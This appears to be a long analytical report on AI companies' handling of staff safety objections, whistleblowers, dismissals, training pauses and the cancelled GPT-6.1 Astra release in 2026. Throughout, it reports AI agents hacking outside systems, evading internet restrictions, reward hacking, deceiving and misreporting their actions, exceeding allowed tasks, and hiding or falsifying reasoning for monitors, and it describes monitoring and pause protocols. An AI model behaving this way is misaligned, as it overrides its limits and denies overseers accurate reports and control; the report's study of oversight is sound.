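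The dismissals may also make these assessments less useful. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These reports come from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff before and after the dismissals. The fear is still plausible, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

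In their letter of 29 October, the Democratic lawmakers put 11 sets of questions to Altman and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what each researcher had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to outside safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

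OpenAI has reason to worry about secrecy. In October, the authorities arrested one of its engineers, who is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the leadership. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest alongside the dismissals, but nothing connects the researchers to it. Still, an employer that fears spies may become less patient with any employee who uses an unapproved app.

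### How to tell retaliation from discipline

The researchers disagree somewhat about why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak believes it was because he had spent months warning about monitoring. *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026) summarises an interview in which he and Balesni said the company had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests. But Balesni has also said part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

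American courts have a procedure for such claims, set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination. The employee first presents evidence that suggests an unlawful motive. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext. But California's Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that whistleblowers suing under the state's section 1102.5 don't have to prove pretext. As under SB 53, they can win if their report merely contributed to the dismissal.

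Both accounts of the OpenAI case could be partly true. The three researchers may have broken a rule, and managers may have punished them more harshly because they were critics. Their internal warnings might count as protected reports under SB 53 if a court agreed that models which cannot be monitored pose a specific and substantial danger, but their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would not. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI would have dismissed a researcher who had done the same things but never criticised the company.

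Written reasons would help to answer that. If, before the dispute became public, OpenAI had given each researcher a letter naming the rule, the document and the date, it would have been harder for the company to find new reasons later. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details but doesn't explain why it couldn't give them to the researchers in writing. Balesni has invited it to do so.

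The lack of a letter is only weak evidence of retaliation. A cautious employer might avoid writing anything that could appear in a lawsuit, and a company investigating a leak may want to hide how much it knows. OpenAI also has a reason to stay vague whether its case is strong or weak, because telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done made the company look worse, according to thezvi.

OpenAI's treatment of comparable breaches would be much better evidence, and the company probably has that information. Its investigators questioned other employees about the leak, and some of those employees may also have used Signal to talk to outsiders. Suppose the investigators found unapproved chats on ten people's phones, and the company dismissed only the three who were prominent critics. If it had chosen three of the ten without regard to their criticism, the probability of choosing those three would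 be 1 in 120. If it had dismissed all ten, their criticism would probably have made no difference.

This comparison works only if the breaches were equally serious. One of the three might have sent a secret document while the other seven discussed routine matters. An investigator would also need to know how OpenAI had treated earlier offenders, including loyal ones, and whether anyone had warned them first. Wang's case seems easiest to compare, because the company's IT records should show who else kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and when she asked the company to remove hers. Because OpenAI said that the access was not the problem, it is more important to find out what the problem was.

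The timing of the dismissals is harder to interpret. They came soon after months of criticism from the researchers, but also within weeks of a leak, which gives OpenAI an independent reason to have acted when it did. The leak concerned the kind of model design the researchers objected to. Both an honest investigator and a vindictive one would naturally have focused on people who knew that design well and were unhappy with it. It would be more revealing to know whether managers had discussed removing any of the three before 1 September.

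An independent reviewer could look at all of this without publishing trade secrets. The reviewer would need the investigation file, the managers' messages from before the inquiry, and the names of everyone questioned. The reviewer could ask the three researchers to waive their privacy. Current staff would need a confidential way to give evidence, which employees reportedly lacked in the 2024 review of Altman. The Safety and Security Committee is the obvious body to commission the review, because it received the researchers' letter and doesn't depend on the executives who dismissed them.

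### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team at Google with a colleague, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their biases, energy use and capacity to mislead. Google managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how they had reached their conclusion, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. In December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

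Google gave more detailed reasons than OpenAI. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the paper for review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks before, and that it left out research on reducing the harms it described. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised the company to colleagues.

Because Google had named a rule, other employees could compare her treatment with their own. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. One colleague's experience doesn't settle whether Google applied the rule consistently, but it is relevant evidence.

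Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Timnit Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at the company, but he did not concede that Google had been wrong. In February 2021, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. As at OpenAI, an accusation about information security followed a dispute about safety or ethics, and outsiders couldn't see the files.

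The paper appeared in March 2021 and became widely known. Google failed to keep its name off the criticism, but Gebru and Mitchell had lost the jobs that let them influence the company's models.

### Which cases reach the press

These cases cannot show how often AI companies ignore their safety staff, because a researcher whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to contact a journalist.

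If journalists hear about failures much more often than successes, the share of published cases that are failures is a poor measure of how well AI companies handle safety objections. Suppose that companies receive 100 serious safety objections in a year and handle 80 well, and that journalists hear about one of the 80 successes and ten of the 20 failures. Ten of the 11 published cases, or 91%, will be failures. If the companies instead handled only 20 well and journalists found successes and failures at the same rates as before, about 99% of published cases would be failures.

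The number of published failures would rise from ten to 40, which seems more informative. But that number also depends on how many people a company employs, how closely journalists follow it, and how many former employees are willing to talk. OpenAI attracts more press attention than most of its competitors. Its frequent appearance in these reports is a reason to examine it closely, and several former employees see a pattern, but neither fact shows that it treats dissenters worse than xAI or Meta does.

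Some failures also stay hidden. Senator Warren's office noted in 2024 that OpenAI's employees seemed to have aired their safety concerns only after a product was on the market. Until May of that year, the company's agreements discouraged former employees from criticizing it. A company with no published cases may have listened to its staff, or its legal agreements may have kept their objections from becoming public.

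## Case reports: pauses, cancelled releases and staff pressure in 2026

Journalists rarely hear about successful objections, but companies often announce their own pauses. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had stopped training, suspended tests or held back a model for safety reasons. These decisions could show that a minority judgement prevailed, but only if someone objected while leadership wanted to go ahead.

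### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the hack and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

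OpenAI does not name anyone who called for the pause or say who approved it. Altman, the chief executive, seems to have shared the concern by the time the company announced the pause. He told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI's own rules also favoured a delay, because the Preparedness Framework does not let it keep developing a Critical model without specifying adequate safeguards.

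OpenAI admits that before the hack it did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra. This is close to what the two employees who warned executives about monitoring had reportedly wanted months before. The executives rejected their prediction, which later came true.

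OpenAI says the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a dollar total. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) points out that the 20% doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's internal computing, but still considers it a substantial burden.

Under one of OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an automated alert can stop a training run by default. OpenAI offers its employees nothing as strong, and a researcher who reports a safety concern to the compliance team has no right to any delay. A hold of five working days for employees' concerns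 would work in a similar way, but more slowly.

A default pause works only if people are willing to interrupt an expensive run. The system was tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied, that was about five times as long as it allows, though staff may have contained the agent sooner, or the alert may not have had the highest priority.

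OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. The first warning came from software, and there is no report that anyone in leadership resisted it.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI's researchers flagged this behaviour during testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

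Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company has not said who made it. Jain said that "there's a trade-off", and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in another respect, giving up less often when a task became hard. The decision sounds close, and someone may well have argued for release, but if the researchers who ran the tests and the executives who read the results agreed from the start, there was no minority judgement to protect.

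The commercial cost of the cancellation is hard to estimate. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and it cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference. But it still had new models to sell. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

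This is still better evidence than a paused training run, because the company cancelled a planned launch after its own staff reported bad results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI considerable credit but objects that a private company should not make such decisions alone. An employee who objects to a release has the same reason to worry, because as far as outsiders can tell, the leadership could just as freely have rejected the test results.

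OpenAI could make the case much more informative by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and what the leadership had intended to do before it received the recommendation.

### Anthropic's suspended tests and delayed training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. It had noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without completing the assigned task. The model had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules the model learns from.

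By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach them to hide their reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of these environments and removed the flagged ones until they were fixed.

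The same month, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its earlier work. This is the clearest case at either company of one team's view of a risk overriding other teams' plans. But the security team could hardly have moved so many people without leadership's support, and protecting a model from thieves also protects the company's most valuable property.

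Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after discovering that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It also briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when the company disclosed the pauses. Anthropic attributes these decisions to the incidents and does not describe any internal dispute over the decisions.

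It does describe a smaller kind of override. Automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. In the earlier example of a fresh review, the second set of reviewers was worth having only if it upheld at least about 69% of valid objections. Anthropic doesn't say how many valid flags its reviewers upheld. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags, and the same change makes sense for objections from people.

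On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay, moving the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large language model. He said Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

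Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, which will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

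*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

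All of this is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some delay for safety. It is much weaker evidence about dissent, because the company presents each decision as its own and names no one who had to fight for it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong. An employee might notice first, and the promise would then depend on whether her objection reached him and whether he believed her.

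### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, staff at several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list of signatories from that day, with 1,134 entries. The list included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei and Jared Kaplan from Anthropic signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki and Saachi Jain from OpenAI. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

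This support showed that the general worry about speed was not confined to a powerless minority. But the letter asked a government to develop tools for slowing down if necessary. It did not ask any company to delay a particular model, so executives could endorse it without giving anything up. A researcher at a company where everyone had signed could still be the only person there who thought its next model was too dangerous to release.

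About 24% of the signatories (267 people) remained anonymous, although some of the most senior people in the industry signed under their own names. The anonymous signatories may have feared retaliation or wanted to avoid publicity. Even so, the list showed employees how many colleagues shared their concern. An employee at Anthropic could count hundreds of allies, and in Asch's experiments one was enough for most people to resist an otherwise unanimous majority.

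### Coxon's resignation and the staff coalition

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had signed the letter. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he publicly resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He later said his concern had built up gradually and that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had added to it.

One of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic responded in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another thought it was good that he had, in effect, "taken the group chat public", according to a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times. These messages suggest that many employees already shared Coxon's view and knew that others did too. But members of these chats may have been unusually worried, so the messages can't show how common his view was across the company.

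Other employees then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI would kill everyone. Employees who say such things probably don't expect to lose their jobs for it, though OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October may have changed that for its staff.

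Coxon quit and spoke out, combining what Hirschman called exit and voice, but his departure also left Anthropic with one fewer internal critic. Two days later, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". A coalition could help where whistleblower laws don't, because managers can overrule one researcher much more easily than several teams who object together. No company has yet attributed a decision to the coalition's efforts.

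Some employees went further than the July letter and urged executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Executives had reasons to refuse: Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese companies had competitive models, and an agreement among American companies to stop could break antitrust law. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down if its rivals did too. An employee who objects to an OpenAI release can't make a rival such as Google slow down.

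### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had hardened his position because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and because the Hugging Face hack had shown that agents could carry out attacks nobody had asked for. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

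Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, then agree with other companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then try to coordinate globally. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

This was a major change in tone, but Amodei didn't grant the stop that the most worried employees wanted. He rejected a halt in September and in November called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He sided with the employees who wanted slower progress, but those who wanted a stop remained a minority.

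His proposal could still help future objectors. An embedded evaluator who talks to staff every day might hear about a disputed test result that never reached the board. But thezvi thinks the commitment to employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's limits on unapproved contact with its assessors would also make conversations between staff and evaluators harder.

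### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

In early October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he had resigned because the company had "thrived by trial and error" and this approach no longer worked as AI became more capable. He accused OpenAI of failing to take the necessary care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

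Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and adopt several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. His comparison was about engineering and planning, but nuclear regulators also have formal procedures for staff who disagree with a decision. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

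Robinson's resignation is a useful check on OpenAI's own account. He had worked on its safety team and still thought the company was moving too fast, even though it had cancelled a major release only days earlier. A company can stop a model that fails its tests and still schedule too little time for testing. His complaint about trial and error is also hard to raise through OpenAI's reporting channels, because it concerns how the whole company works rather than a decision that reviewers could reopen.

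### Whether staff pressure caused the pauses

Employees protested and companies slowed down in the same few months, but the order of events only partly supports the conclusion that the protests caused the slowdowns.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Anthropic discards three days of training and later freezes its training environments | Company decision |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face | Incident |
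| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff pressure |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | Incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of Astra | Company decision |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports its two-week training pause | Company announcement |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports its own pauses | Company announcement |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Staff pressure |
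| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Company announcement |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets around its internet restrictions | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company decision |
| 3 October | The press reports Robinson's resignation | Staff pressure |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus mentions a delay to pretraining | Company announcement |
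| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | Market listing |
| 30 November | Amodei gives details of the delay | Company announcement |

Coxon resigned after both companies announced their summer pauses, and Robinson's essay appeared after OpenAI cancelled its release, so neither resignation can explain those decisions. OpenAI also restricted its research runs immediately after the Hugging Face hack, probably before the letter appeared. Employees may have been pressing executives in private all along, but each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident that would have given almost any leadership a reason to stop.

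Such a pause is weak evidence that staff pressure influences a company's safety decisions. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, perhaps 95% of companies where staff pressure has influence would pause training, but so would 80% of companies where it has none. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so a pause raises the probability from 50% to 54%.

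Anthropic had already chosen the direction of Amodei's essay before Coxon resigned. On 31 August, a week before the resignation, the company wrote that it supported coordinated pacing and would say more about its contribution "in the coming weeks". The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, and he may have affected its timing or urgency. His resignation probably had more effect on the essay's audience. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream and helped to ensure that the essay was well received.

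Officials were also putting pressure on the companies. OpenAI voluntarily told the Trump administration about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Senators from both parties called for investigations the week Coxon resigned. An executive who expects new regulation has a reason to show restraint even if no employee asks for it.

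Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the case most likely to have been influenced by staff, because it followed months of protest and Amodei says no incident caused it. But it also came shortly before or during the sale of Anthropic's shares. A listing can encourage caution, since another breach would alarm investors, or discourage it, since a delay costs revenue. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

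The February rollback and the April freeze came before any of these public incidents, so Anthropic was apparently willing to act on safety concerns without outside pressure. But the company chose which episodes to disclose, so readers can't infer from these two how often it did so.

The warning about monitoring at OpenAI reportedly came before the hack and the improvements came after it, which makes this case closer to a controlled comparison. The main change in between seems to have been the hack rather than the quality of the argument. Earlier warnings can still matter after an accident, because the people who gave them may already know what needs fixing.

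Employees still have some power. In 2023, a letter signed by about 95% of OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back within days. That is less encouraging for a researcher whose safety objection is a minority view, because she doesn't have that level of support.

### Disagreement in print

Companies rarely disclose who disagreed about a pause, but some published reviews show who disagreed with a safety assessment. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model would contribute to a catastrophe by covertly acting against its developers or users. Alongside it, the company released reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR, an outside organisation. Both reviews criticised parts of the argument but accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low, though not negligible.

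The reviewers' criticisms therefore did not overturn the conclusion, and they could not have delayed the release because the report assessed models already in use. The company would have faced a much harder test if either review had found the risk too high before it decided whether to launch.

Anthropic has continued to publish assessments of this kind, including an update on alignment risk in April 2026 and a Risk Report in August. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now has a section on external review of Risk Reports, and it also planned to have METR independently review the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. thezvi has found that risk reports from leading companies often reveal things that embarrass them, but he worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for such reports without taking it seriously. He also asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

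Reviewers may also miss the same problems as the people whose work they review. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" in the models involved in its 2026 incidents. If the people who write a risk report and those who review it rely on the same audits, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. An outside reviewer such as METR adds more if it can run its own tests.

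Published disagreement is good evidence that a company protects the record, because publishing an objection preserves it. If the virus researcher's four-page memo had appeared beside the company's report, her manager could not have reduced it to one line, and nobody could have lost it in a reorganisation. After an accident, investigators could compare her prediction with what happened. A company that wanted to bury objections would also be unlikely to publish signed ones that its critics could use.

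A company's publication of a critical review is weak evidence that objections can change its decisions. The company chooses the reviewers and writes the conclusion, and it may find criticism easy to publish because the model is already on sale. Suppose 60% of companies where objections can change decisions would publish critical reviews, compared with 40% of companies where they can't. An outsider who starts with a 25% estimate that objections matter at a company would raise it only to about 33% after seeing such a review.

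Most employees would not get even this much. Anthropic's stress-testing team had an official role in reviewing the sabotage report, and its leader, Hubinger, is already known for his fears about AI. A researcher outside the team would need another way to attach her disagreement to a published report. A company could invite any employee who worked on the tests to submit a signed objection before the release decision, then publish it with sensitive details removed. To show that objections could affect the decision, the company would also have to publish its dated draft and final conclusions and explain what changed.

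## Surveys, interviews and counts of reports

An invitation to submit signed objections would help only if employees knew about and trusted it. Few people have asked employees whether they know about and trust their existing reporting channels.

### What employees told AIWI

AIWI was running an anonymous survey of employees at leading AI companies in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results to Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge how serious a risk was. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None was confident that government officials would understand a report or act on it. Fifty-five percent worked at a company that says it has a whistleblowing policy but did not know about the policy or where to find it. The vast majority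 had received no training.

Koch reported these results as percentages without giving the number of respondents. As few as 11 people could have produced them all, since 6 of 11 is 55%, 10 of 11 is 91%, and 5 or 6 of 11 is about half. The real number may be much larger, and it greatly affects how much can be inferred from the unanimous answer. If 11 randomly chosen employees all doubted that officials would understand them, up to 24% of the workforce could still believe the opposite, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 respondents, that limit would fall to 3%.

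The respondents were not a random sample. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network, and later added a public call. All the respondents supported publishing whistleblowing policies, which AIWI was campaigning for, so the survey may have reached mostly sympathisers. Sympathisers are probably more distrustful than their colleagues and know more about whistleblowing, so the survey may exaggerate distrust and understate how many employees have never heard of their company's policy.

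The doubts about judging risk are plausible, because many safety disputes concern how to interpret a result. A senior member of one company's safety staff told AIWI that this uncertainty was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior employees often rated it lower, although Koch warned that the difference might be due to the small sample. AIWI's Third Opinion service passes anonymous questions from employees in this position to independent experts. The questions must not contain confidential information, so the service could help someone who wonders whether a general type of behaviour is dangerous, but a researcher who needs an opinion on a particular virus test may have to leave out the details that matter.

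Some employees also expect to suffer for using the official channels. One respondent predicted "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", according to AIWI, and a former employee said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. Koch said staff at a company he did not name were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board.

The Cognitive Revolution also includes the story of a Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct and lost their job. The employee happened to have a friend who knew a lawyer with some experience of whistleblowing. They had also used the word "fraud", as Koch remembered it, in internal emails, which helped to establish legal protection. Somebody with an honest scientific disagreement would have no grounds for using that word. Google tried to have the case thrown out and eventually settled.

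AIWI has since started another survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published any results yet. To check that respondents work at these companies, it asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, removes contradictory responses and monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The page that describes these checks also promises "no metadata collection", a contradiction that nervous employees might notice.

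Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies. That may encourage people to answer, but a researcher can't tell from an average across six companies whether her own is one of the better ones.

### Interviews about unreleased models

Well before these surveys, the news article *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies.

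In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about the companies' unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

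An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, citing the delay in pretraining as evidence. Anthropic seems to accept much of what the worried employees believe about the danger, but that doesn't give them a say in what the company does next.

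With two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the dispute. But the sources can't show how common these fears are, because reporters look for people with something to say, and some of the sources work outside the companies. The July letter, with 863 signatories from Anthropic and OpenAI, is better evidence that concern is widespread, though its signatories were responding to a much milder question.

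The sources also disagreed with one another. Some thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was a separate debate about keeping the best models for internal use. That compromise would satisfy people who opposed release but not people who opposed training, so "employees are worried" can describe several different minorities.

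### Counts of anonymous disclosures

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke to the press anonymously. AIWI classes 16 of them as related to AI safety. It says these outnumber all the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. It describes only six named whistleblowers, some of whom worked on social media or self-driving cars.

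Of the 16 anonymous cases, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None concerns Google DeepMind. These counts are not a ranking of the companies, because AIWI selected the cases.

AIWI's definition of a safety case is also broad. Its 16 cases include slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres and a Pentagon contract criticised by a former Pentagon official. Only a few resemble a minority safety judgement. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. In another, former employees of X and xAI said safety staff had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could be used to make sexual images of children.

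AIWI credits these disclosures with consequences. The best example is at Meta. After an employee's disclosure to Reuters, the company confirmed and then revised an internal policy that had let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children. A French police raid on xAI's offices is weaker evidence, because it came only days after the story about the warnings and police usually need longer than that to prepare a raid.

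Anonymity also has limits. According to one unnamed source, OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, then fed it news articles to work out who could have leaked the information in them. If that is true, an employee deciding whether to talk to a reporter has to consider how many colleagues saw the same document.

In most of the cases AIWI studied, the employee first raised the concern internally, and usually went outside the company after that failed. This fits what Transformer's reporter found, but AIWI's cases, like those in the press, are little evidence of how often internal reports fail.

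### Anthropic's count of zero

Companies have much better information than outsiders, and Anthropic has released a little of it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

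That answer is narrower than the question because it leaves out employees who simply disagreed with the report's conclusion. Anthropic's voluntary commitments also describe three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes only the last as specifically for noncompliance, so that channel could receive no reports even if employees argued at length in the forum.

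METR had little opportunity to check. Anthropic asked for interview volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published its review. That interview was about a separate set of technical assurances, and METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One of those assurances needed correcting. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Perhaps no employee had noticed the mistake, but either way, the absence of reports did not mean that the company's account was right.

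A count of zero reports is ambiguous even when a company is honest about it. Suppose employees at one company have one serious concern in a year, with a 60% chance of being reported. The probability of zero reports is 40%. Employees at a second company have five serious concerns, but they are so wary that each concern has only a 10% chance of being reported. The probability of zero reports there is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the company with more concerns and warier employees is more likely to announce that it had no reports.

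Koch estimates that only a few thousand people in the world are in a position to notice the most serious problems with controlling AI. Divided among several companies, they might produce only a handful of reports a year at each one, so a fall from three to zero could easily be due to chance.

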